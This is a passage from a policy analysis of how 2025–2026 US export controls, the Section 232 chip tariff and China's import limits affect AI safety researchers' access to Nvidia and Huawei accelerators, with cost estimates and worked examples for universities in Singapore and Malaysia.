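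Chips already in stock are a harder case. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, and its combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. American companies evidently preferred to buy newer chips, but they still wanted to rent older ones. The median cloud rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025.

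Price may explain part of this. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, while American online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000. IFP would count an export from stock as a diversion if even one American customer wanted the chip at the Chinese price and could not get it. A university paying full price could plausibly be such a customer, since the Chinese price would save it $24,000 to $56,000 on eight chips. But the rule doesn't require exporters to offer Americans the Chinese price, although the September text of the GAIN AI Act would have.

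An exporter such as Nvidia cannot fully answer the question about foundry capacity, because it does not know how TSMC would otherwise use the capacity that an export order takes up. BIS would have to ask TSMC, which, as IAPS notes, has no incentive to report how it allocates capacity. A strict reading of the condition would have blocked nearly all newly made H200s in 2026. BIS approved sales to about ten Chinese companies anyway, so it presumably either expected Nvidia to supply them from stock or accepted Nvidia's assurances.

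### The 50% cap

If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to customers in the United States, it may export up to 500,000 to China. The binding text sets the limit by total processing performance rather than units, but every H200 has the same score, so the limit is still 500,000.

The cap depends only on the American total. If that total were one million chips, Nvidia could export 500,000, whether the buyers were five cloud companies or a thousand universities. The count starts from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States. An H200 that a cloud company bought in 2024 still counts toward the cap in 2026, so Nvidia can comply without supplying any more chips in the United States.

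Nvidia does not publish its American H200 sales, so outside estimates of the cap vary. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s worldwide, 85% of them to American customers, which would allow exports of 850,000. IFP assumed slightly higher worldwide sales but an American share of 75%, and estimated a cap of about 787,500.

Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, gave a much higher figure. He said the rule would allow "about two million advanced AI chips like the H200", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. That is about as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owns.

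Khan's figure makes sense if it includes chips other than the H200. The H100 is also below the rule's performance ceilings, and CFR's *New AI Chip Export Policy China Strategically Incoherent and Unenforceable* put American sales at around two million H200s and probably another two million H100s, half of which would be two million chips. CNAS calculated that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every chip that the rule newly allows, but it expected licences only for chips on which the government collects its 25% share. That excludes the H100, so a limit of 800,000 to a million chips is more realistic.

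IAPS expected the cap to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first as American sales continued. This looks too high. If Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, that quarter's sales raised the H200 cap by less than 12,000.

In principle, the cap gives Nvidia a reason to favour American buyers, since it can export one more H200 to China for every two it sells in the United States. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, well above the cap, so Nvidia might have gained by discounting H200s for American universities and small cloud companies. But China's limits on purchases kept deliveries far below the American cap, so Nvidia had little reason to offer such discounts.

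### Screening of Chinese customers

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses. It must also obtain a description of how the buyer will screen its own customers, describe the site's physical security, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Khan doubted that the government could enforce these terms on Chinese cloud providers. IAPS explains that enforcement would be hard because the H200 has no remote off switch, BIS could hardly detect who is using a data centre in China, and a company that has already received a large order has less to fear from losing the next one.

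One of the terms could affect safety researchers in other countries. Unless BIS agrees, a Chinese buyer that runs a cloud service may not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence. Alibaba runs such a service and publishes Qwen, the family of open-weight models used in *THINKSAFE*. Read literally, the term would stop Alibaba from publishing a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could download it. It is unclear whether BIS intended this. If it did, and Chinese companies complied, researchers would have fewer new models to study.

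### Testing in the United States

An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves for China. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It measures the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, and confirms that none exceeds the figures on the licence application. It can test a sample of each batch, as long as it chooses the sample itself.

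The testing condition is the easiest to enforce, because an outside laboratory measures a physical product. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. The tests don't measure American supply, but they must take place in the United States, where the government can tax the chips.

### How a tariff collects the government's share

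When President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he said that the United States would receive 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import duty. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for chips exported to China from the United States, and presumes denial for shipments from anywhere else. The chips therefore enter the United States first, where the importer pays 25% of their value and the laboratory tests them before they go to China.

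Trump imposed the duty on January 14, 2026, in Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this one. Otherwise, the government would have had to return its share when the chips left for China.

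The tariff covers very few products. The annex in the Federal Register taxes a chip only if its performance falls within one of two narrow ranges:

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | Chip it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 GB/s | Nvidia H200 |
| Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 GB/s | AMD MI325X |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives these same two chips as examples. The tariff doesn't cover the H100, because its memory is too slow, or Blackwell chips, because their processors are too fast.

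The proclamation does not mention sales to China. In *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent infers the connection from the matching products, the testing rule and Trump's earlier promise of 25%, and says this would be a novel use of Section 232. IAPS thinks a court might reject the arrangement, but Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to sue. IAPS estimates that the duty could raise at most $6.75 billion, which matches a 25% duty on a million chips at $27,000 each.

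### What the exemptions are worth to researchers

The tariff does not apply to chips for use in US data centres, research and development, startups or the public sector. It also exempts repairs and most consumer and industrial uses, and the Commerce Secretary can add other exemptions.

At $27,000 a chip, the duty would be $6,750. A research group that imports eight H200s saves $54,000 by claiming an exemption, enough to buy two more. The saving could be larger if the chips arrive inside a finished server, because the tariff also covers products that contain them. However, the tariff and the exemption began on the same day, so the group is no better off than it was in 2025.

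The research exemption is broad enough for safety work. The annex defines research and development to include any "systematic, intensive study directed toward greater knowledge", which would cover interpretability, evaluation and training experiments. It does not limit the exemption to universities or companies. The research must involve "these chips", which presumably includes research run on them, although a strict customs officer might take it to mean only research about them.

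A small laboratory could not use the data-centre exemption, which requires a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI, because eight H200s draw less than 6 kilowatts. The startup exemption uses a category from securities law, the "emerging growth company", which fits young businesses better than non-profits. Public universities and national laboratories might qualify under the public-sector exemption as well as the research exemption.

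U.S. Customs and Border Protection set the additional duty on exempt uses at zero. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the agency's instructions don't explain how importers should prove an exempt use, though for other goods it requires documents that show how the buyer used them. The importer is often a server maker, so a university may have to document its research for a supplier that would rather add the duty to the price.

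A non-profit that rents computing time doesn't import chips, so it benefits from the exemption only if its cloud provider would otherwise have passed the duty on. Spread over four years of constant use, the $6,750 duty on a chip comes to about 19 cents an hour, or 5% of the $4.00 that an H200 cost to rent at the end of 2025. For a project the size of *Alignment Pretraining*, with eight chips for seven months, that would add about $8,000 to a bill of $164,000. The exemption may prevent an increase of that size, but it gives the provider no reason to cut its prices.

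A cloud company with a new 100-megawatt site is clearly exempt, but a smaller one must qualify as a startup or show that its customers do research. Smaller companies are more likely to offer short contracts without a large deposit, so the non-profits that depend on these companies are the least certain to be protected.

The tariff has cost American buyers little so far. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow performance ranges probably mattered at least as much, since they leave out Blackwell chips.

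### The overdue tariff review

Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to report to him by July 1, 2026, on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Commerce had not published a review by August 27, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026).

On the same day, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that officials were considering a second, much broader round of tariffs, which might cover whole servers and drop the exemptions for data centres, research and startups. Under this plan, companies could import a quota of chips duty-free, in proportion to the production they had promised in the United States. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed part of this in September, when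 he said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariffs and that others should expect to.

A duty on all AI servers would matter far more to researchers than the January tariff does, because it would raise the price of Blackwell machines as well as H200s, and cloud companies could pass the cost on to every customer. If the quotas went to chipmakers and large server companies, a university's access to duty-free hardware would depend on its supplier.

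No broader chip tariff appears to have followed by early December. In late November, the administration proposed separate tariffs on goods from more than a dozen countries, but Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that chips and servers are largely exempt.

### Licences, deliveries and the halt

Nvidia said on February 25 that it had a licence for a small number of H200s but no revenue from them yet, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting production (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026).

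By mid-May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that each could buy up to 75,000 chips. They could together buy up to about 750,000, just under IFP's estimate of the cap. The first sizeable deliveries to mainland China came only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

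Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If these were all H200s at $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips and about $600 million in duty. The true figures may be lower because the total may include other Hopper chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said China had already been refusing most deliveries. Neither article suggests that BIS stopped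 the sales because they had harmed American supply.

The halt could free some manufacturing capacity for American customers, as the switch to Vera Rubin did in March, but the amount is uncertain. Nvidia may have made few H200s after early March, because its stock of 700,000 and the 250,000 it had made by then were enough to cover all the known deliveries and the chips in Hong Kong. Any freed capacity will go mostly to newer chips, which large cloud companies and AI developers have already ordered. Kress said the backlog of demand for those chips was big enough to make up for sales lost to new export restrictions.

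The chips in Hong Kong could make more difference to researchers. CNAS, IFP and CFR estimate that American customers own between 1.6 and 2 million H200s, so another 600,000 would increase the number in the country by roughly a third. They would probably enter duty-free if they went to a large data centre, and they are the kind of older chip that safety researchers can use and sometimes afford to rent. But the January rule doesn't require exported chips to be offered back to American buyers when China won't admit them, and it is unclear who owns the stockpile or whether anyone plans to bring it back.

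## US export licences and researchers in other countries

American export rules also affect researchers who have no connection with China. A university in Singapore or Brazil uses the same Nvidia chips as one in California, and US law applies to those chips abroad even when a Taiwanese company builds them into a server. A Biden administration rule would have let universities buy small quantities without a licence, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration's replacement took effect on November 19, 2026, and appears to have no such exemption.

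### The AI Diffusion rule and small orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country and the size of the order.

Buyers in 18 allied countries could have imported as many chips as they wanted. The list included the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada, all of which have public institutes for AI safety. It left out Singapore, which also has one, and 17 of the EU's 27 members. By default, BIS would have refused licences for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

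Every other country had a cap. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default as 790 million TPP (the measure of arithmetic speed in US export rules), or about 49,900 H100s. A country could have as much as doubled its cap by making security commitments to the US government.

Small orders needed no licence. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a single buyer could have received chips with a combined 26.9 million TPP each calendar year, in any number of shipments. Export Compliance Daily quotes the same figure from the rule. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the annual limit in H100s was:

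26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699

That is 212 servers with eight chips each. The same number of H200s would cost about $46 million at $27,000 a chip.

The exemption also protected small buyers from the country caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its guidance that chips approved under a licence counted against the cap, and that small orders needed no licence. A university could therefore have bought a server even after commercial data centres had used up the country's allocation.

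The Biden White House said that most chip orders, especially those from universities and research organisations, would fall within the limit. The rule's preamble also said that it would not affect "the vast majority of AI technology". The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), called this claim "simply incorrect" and complained that BIS had not formally consulted the industry. The government was right at least about universities, because even the best-resourced ones typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs, far below the limit. But a national supercomputer with several thousand chips would have needed a licence if it was outside the 18 allied countries.

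Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the industry and American allies had protested against the original rule. Its withdrawal did not immediately harm small buyers, because BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement along with the exemption. For the next 18 months, a university in Singapore could buy H100s without a licence.

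### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion rule. It requires licences for chips sent to five more countries, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to China. Licence terms now depend on the destination:

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips | How BIS reviews applications |
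|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including the UK, Japan and most of the EU | Not normally | Not applicable |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Case by case |
| The United Arab Emirates and some other countries, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia | Yes, with some exceptions | Presumes approval |
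| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumes denial, except for some lower-performance chips for China and Macau |

Companies headquartered in the last group need a licence wherever they operate. The UK's AI Security Institute and its Japanese counterpart can buy chips for use in their own countries without one.

Under the review policies described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS starts from a presumption of approval for a buyer in the United Arab Emirates but not for one in Singapore. For the five countries, BIS considers American security and foreign policy, the quality of each country's export controls, and each country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

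American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence. Their suppliers must report each month who received the chips, how many, and where they went. This exclusion could also cover a research centre in Singapore that belongs to an American university, but the rule's summary refers to "companies", and it is unclear whether BIS would count a university as one.

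National Law Review lists no exception for research or small orders. The rule removes the Diffusion rule's low-volume exception, and most other licence exceptions don't apply to the five countries. The main exception that still applies covers private companies that develop, produce or store advanced chips. Several others apply in some circumstances, so a particular purchase might qualify, but a university can't plan on it.

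### A university in Singapore buys one server

If a university in Singapore orders a server with eight H100s for interpretability research, the order needs a licence under the November rule, as it would for any other purpose. A server with eight A100s would need one too. The eight H100s have a combined TPP of 126,656, less than 0.5% of what the Diffusion rule would have let the university import each year without a licence.

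The seller would normally apply for the licence, because the rule binds whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The seller could be a server maker in Taiwan, since the US rules also cover foreign-made servers that contain controlled chips. It could also be a distributor that already has the server in a Singapore warehouse, because the licence requirement covers transfers within the country. For the same reason, the university would presumably need a licence if it later gave the server to another university in Singapore.

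A server already on its way when the rule took effect can still arrive without a licence if delivery is complete within 30 days, by December 19, 2026.

It is still unclear how long a licence will take or how easily BIS will grant one to a university. The university can document its research and promise to keep the server secure, but it can't control the quality of Singapore's export controls or the government's cooperation with BIS. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two Singapore ministries were studying the details of the measure the day after the announcement. A distributor may also decide that the sale is too small to justify the paperwork, since the processors in the order are worth $216,000 at $27,000 a chip.

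The university could instead buy chips below the performance limits that BIS set in 2023. These include the RTX 3090 desktop card and probably the H20, which are adequate for experiments on small open-weight models but slow at training.

It could also rent from an American cloud company with a data centre in Singapore, but at 2024 prices, renting a server for five years cost more than three times as much as buying one. Rented access may not be secure either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes President Trump's comments about possibly restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

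### A researcher elsewhere rents time in Malaysia

The November rule also controls some uses of chips after they reach a data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of 758 H100s. The control applies worldwide, including to data centres that American companies run, and linked data centres count as one.

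A researcher at a British university could rent eight H100s from a Malaysian data centre to test how often an open-weight model deceives its users. The researcher wouldn't need a licence, because the data centre would keep the chips and the university isn't headquartered in a restricted country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. The new rule departs from that advice only for customers from restricted countries and those who work on their behalf.

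Data centres and their suppliers are responsible for obtaining any licence. If a Malaysian operator wants more H100s, its supplier must apply for a licence to ship them. An American operator can avoid this requirement through the exclusion for US companies. Either operator needs a licence if the computing it provides to restricted companies exceeds the 12-million limit, even if it imported its chips before the rule existed, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer of the chips. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

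Researchers may notice the rule mainly through extra questions from data centre operators, who must find out whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An exporter must treat an operator that can't or won't provide this information as a warning sign. A public university's ownership should be easy to check, but a small non-profit with several foreign donors may have to answer more questions.

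Collaboration with Chinese companies is harder to judge. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the control covers a customer outside the restricted countries who trains advanced models for a company based in one of them, or provides models to such a company. A British group that used rented chips to fine-tune a model for Alibaba would probably be covered. It is less clear whether the control would apply if the group published a fine-tuned model that anyone, including Alibaba, could download.

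Eight H100s are about 1% of the 12-million limit, so such a project would rarely need a licence by itself. But the chips would count towards the data centre's total, and an operator close to the limit might turn the group away.

The rule could make rented chips either cheaper or more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 1,500 of them to a Chinese company. If BIS refuses a licence, the operator can keep that customer only by cutting the customer's share to 757 chips, which leaves 1,243 for others instead of 500. Prices in Malaysia might then fall for a while. In the longer term, operators that have to wait for licences will probably add new chips more slowly, and they will pass on some of the cost of checking their customers.

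### Preventing diversion without shutting out small buyers

The government justifies the data-centre control by arguing that controls on shipments alone leave a large gap, because a Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip can train the same model by renting that chip in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives closing this gap as the purpose of the rule.

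The licences for the five countries address a different problem, which is that chips don't always stay where the buyer said they would. WorldECR (2025) reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud after a US investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had got round the restrictions on Nvidia chips. Officials suspected that controlled chips had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of a larger case, involving $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have ended up in China.

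These cases also show why BIS might distrust an exemption for small orders. The Diffusion rule set its limit per buyer, so ten undetected front companies could together have imported almost 17,000 H100s a year without a licence.

However, that limit was far higher than most safety researchers need. An annual exemption of one million TPP would cover 63 H100s, enough for seven eight-chip servers. Smugglers would then need about 270 front companies to import the same 17,000 chips. Restricting the exemption to accredited universities and public institutes would make it even harder to abuse, but would also exclude the non-profits that do much of the field's work.

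The objection to the present rule is that it puts the same requirement on a university with one server as on a commercial data centre with thousands. Holland & Knight expect a "significant new compliance burden" on companies throughout the supply chain. A large data centre can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over thousands of chips, but a distributor selling one server has to recover it from a single customer. BIS exempted one ordinary use from the data-centre control, the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, but gave research no equivalent exemption. Even with the exemption for recommendation systems, shipping chips to the five countries still requires a licence.

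The data-centre control might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale question whether existing law gives BIS authority over everything in the rule, since the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over cloud services. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. A successful challenge on this point would help data centres with Chinese customers but probably not the university in Singapore, because BIS has always had the power to control exports such as a server crossing a border.

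Universities in the five countries are more likely to get relief from BIS, which is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could add an exemption for small orders. Their governments can also try to address BIS's concerns about diversion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

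## China's rules on foreign and domestic chips

A US licence lets a seller ship H200s to a Chinese company, but Chinese officials decide whether the chips may enter the mainland. They have let in few, because the government wants companies to buy accelerators designed in China, especially Huawei's Ascend series. In January 2026, officials were reportedly willing to make exceptions for only a few purposes, including university research.

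### Limits on foreign chips

The strictest limit covers data centres built with public money. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), citing two unnamed sources, reports that the government told new projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* reports that officials had already steered state-backed buyers away from Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, and that many cancelled their contracts.

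These accounts come only from press reports, so the exact wording of the rules is uncertain. The wording matters to researchers because public universities depend on state funding. If a new university cluster counts as a state-funded data centre, the university must use Chinese chips, while a private company that pays for its own data centre can still apply to import Nvidia chips.

Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) reports that, as of early January 2026, officials planned to allow H200s for some commercial uses but bar them from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. Universities were not among the barred users listed. According to Tom's Hardware, regulators also considered requiring H200 buyers to show that they were investing in Chinese accelerators too. A laboratory that can afford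 only one server could not meet that requirement, though a technology company easily could.

### Cheaper power and compute vouchers

Local governments offer subsidies as well as imposing restrictions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips.

The data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips, shows roughly what such a discount is worth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the computers there draw 170 megawatts and that the site cost $6.4 billion. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year of constant use would cost about $119 million, so halving the bill would save roughly 1% of the construction cost each year. That would help with running costs, but a company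 would be unlikely to choose a chip that could not do its work for a saving of that size.

Compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting compute, are more useful to researchers. Unlike the chip limits, they appear in published city policies. Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in July 2025. Shenzhen's measures of December 2024 offer up to 500 million yuan a year for training models, and universities and research institutes can apply as well as companies. Shenzhen pays up to half of a rental contract, with a limit of 10 million yuan. A project like *Alignment Pretraining* would cost about $164,000 at American rental prices, so Shenzhen would pay up to $82,000.

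### The reported exception for university research

On January 13, 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told some technology companies they would approve H200 purchases only under special circumstances. Reuters gave the example as university research, and The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gave it as university research labs. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* gave a narrower example, research and development in partnership with universities.

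A professor could buy a server for interpretability work under the broader reading. Under the narrower one, a company might buy the server and choose which joint projects could use it. Few companies would prioritize an independent study of their own models' failures.

Customs officials also told their agents that week that H200s were not permitted, and one person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". One source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that exemptions for research and universities were still under discussion. None of these accounts mentions a quota, a list of eligible institutions or a way to apply.

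The buyers named in later reports were companies. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) reports that the first approvals, in late January, went to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, those three received permission to buy more than 400,000 chips. In July, however, a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

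That same month, The Information reported a plan to let some of China's biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to ease a shortage. CNA reported that officials wanted companies to use these chips for training and, where possible, to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) said a few other technology companies could soon get similar shipments. According to Tom's Hardware, companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland.

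By the summer, officials favoured chip purchases for training at large companies. Some universities may have received H200s under the January exception, since a purchase of eight chips would rarely make the news, and a company may have bought some for a joint project. But there is no good evidence that researchers ever obtained chips through the exception.

According to the German broadcaster DW, a Reuters review of public tenders from 2025 and early 2026 found that four Chinese universities had bought sensitive systems from the American server maker Super Micro and two more had tried. Reuters had reported in 2024 that universities were obtaining restricted Nvidia chips inside such servers. These purchases depended on finding a supplier, and the supply could stop.

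This route is also expensive. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA.

### What a laboratory gives up with Ascend chips

Huawei's chips are the main alternative. The table compares them with Nvidia's. The figures for the Ascend 950 come from Epoch AI, and those for the older 910C's speed and bandwidth come from TechSoda's *管控AI晶片監管風險*. The 950's TPP is based on its 8-bit speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second.

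| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | About 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | About 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is newer than the 910C but has a lower total processing performance (TPP). According to Epoch AI, this is because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies, whereas Huawei expects to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for the 950. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. It also gave the 950PR slower memory because high-bandwidth memory was scarce.

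The 950DT's specifications look good for generating text. It has the same memory bandwidth as the H20, 50% more memory and more than three times the arithmetic speed, so it should suit the same kinds of safety work.

DeepSeek has since published performance figures from live use. On December 1, 2026, it released the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips for customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* gives the median wait for the first token as 277 milliseconds on the Ascend 950DT and 205 on an unnamed rival. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that, after the first token, the Ascend system produced 138 tokens a second for each user and the rival 239. The industry generally takes the rival to be Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 or GB200.

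A user would barely notice the extra wait, but the difference in output per chip is more serious. At the same prices, each Ascend chip earned 118 yuan an hour and each rival chip 318, so the Ascend did about 37% as much work. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip. If DeepSeek's two chips differed in price by the same ratio, the Ascend would do about three-quarters as much work per dollar spent on chips. DeepSeek did not disclose the Ascend's electricity and maintenance costs, which could change that result.

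Training is harder. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed, so the four training runs of *Alignment Pretraining*, which would take eight H100s about seven months, would take eight 950DTs at least 14 months. They would probably take longer, because Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and uses the hardware less efficiently. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

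Large organisations have since had more success. Huawei says it trained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, entirely on its older 910B chips. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that the company published the parameters and a technical report. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Huawei could assign its own engineers to such problems, an option that a doctoral student with an unexplained crash doesn't have.

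DeepSeek's published code will spare other groups some of this work, although it is designed for large services. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that the October release listed 128 accelerators as the smallest efficient setup. Two features that guarantee identical output from identical input worked only on Nvidia chips. Their absence on other chips is a loss for safety evaluation, because a researcher who compares a model before and after safety training needs to know that a changed answer came from the training rather than from variation between runs.

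A laboratory that does not need the fastest chips might prefer one of Nvidia's weaker products, which still run CUDA. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is roughly $12,000 a card.

### How many Ascend chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's Ascends would use Chinese-made memory.

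As a result, the Horinger data centre is short of chips, not electricity. Epoch AI inferred its capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

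Even so, Horinger has 10,000 times the computing power that one *Alignment Pretraining* project would need at any one time, but small groups have no claim on any of it. Large customers also have plans for the newest chips. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a new campus in Inner Mongolia, half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

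### Beijing's case and its cost

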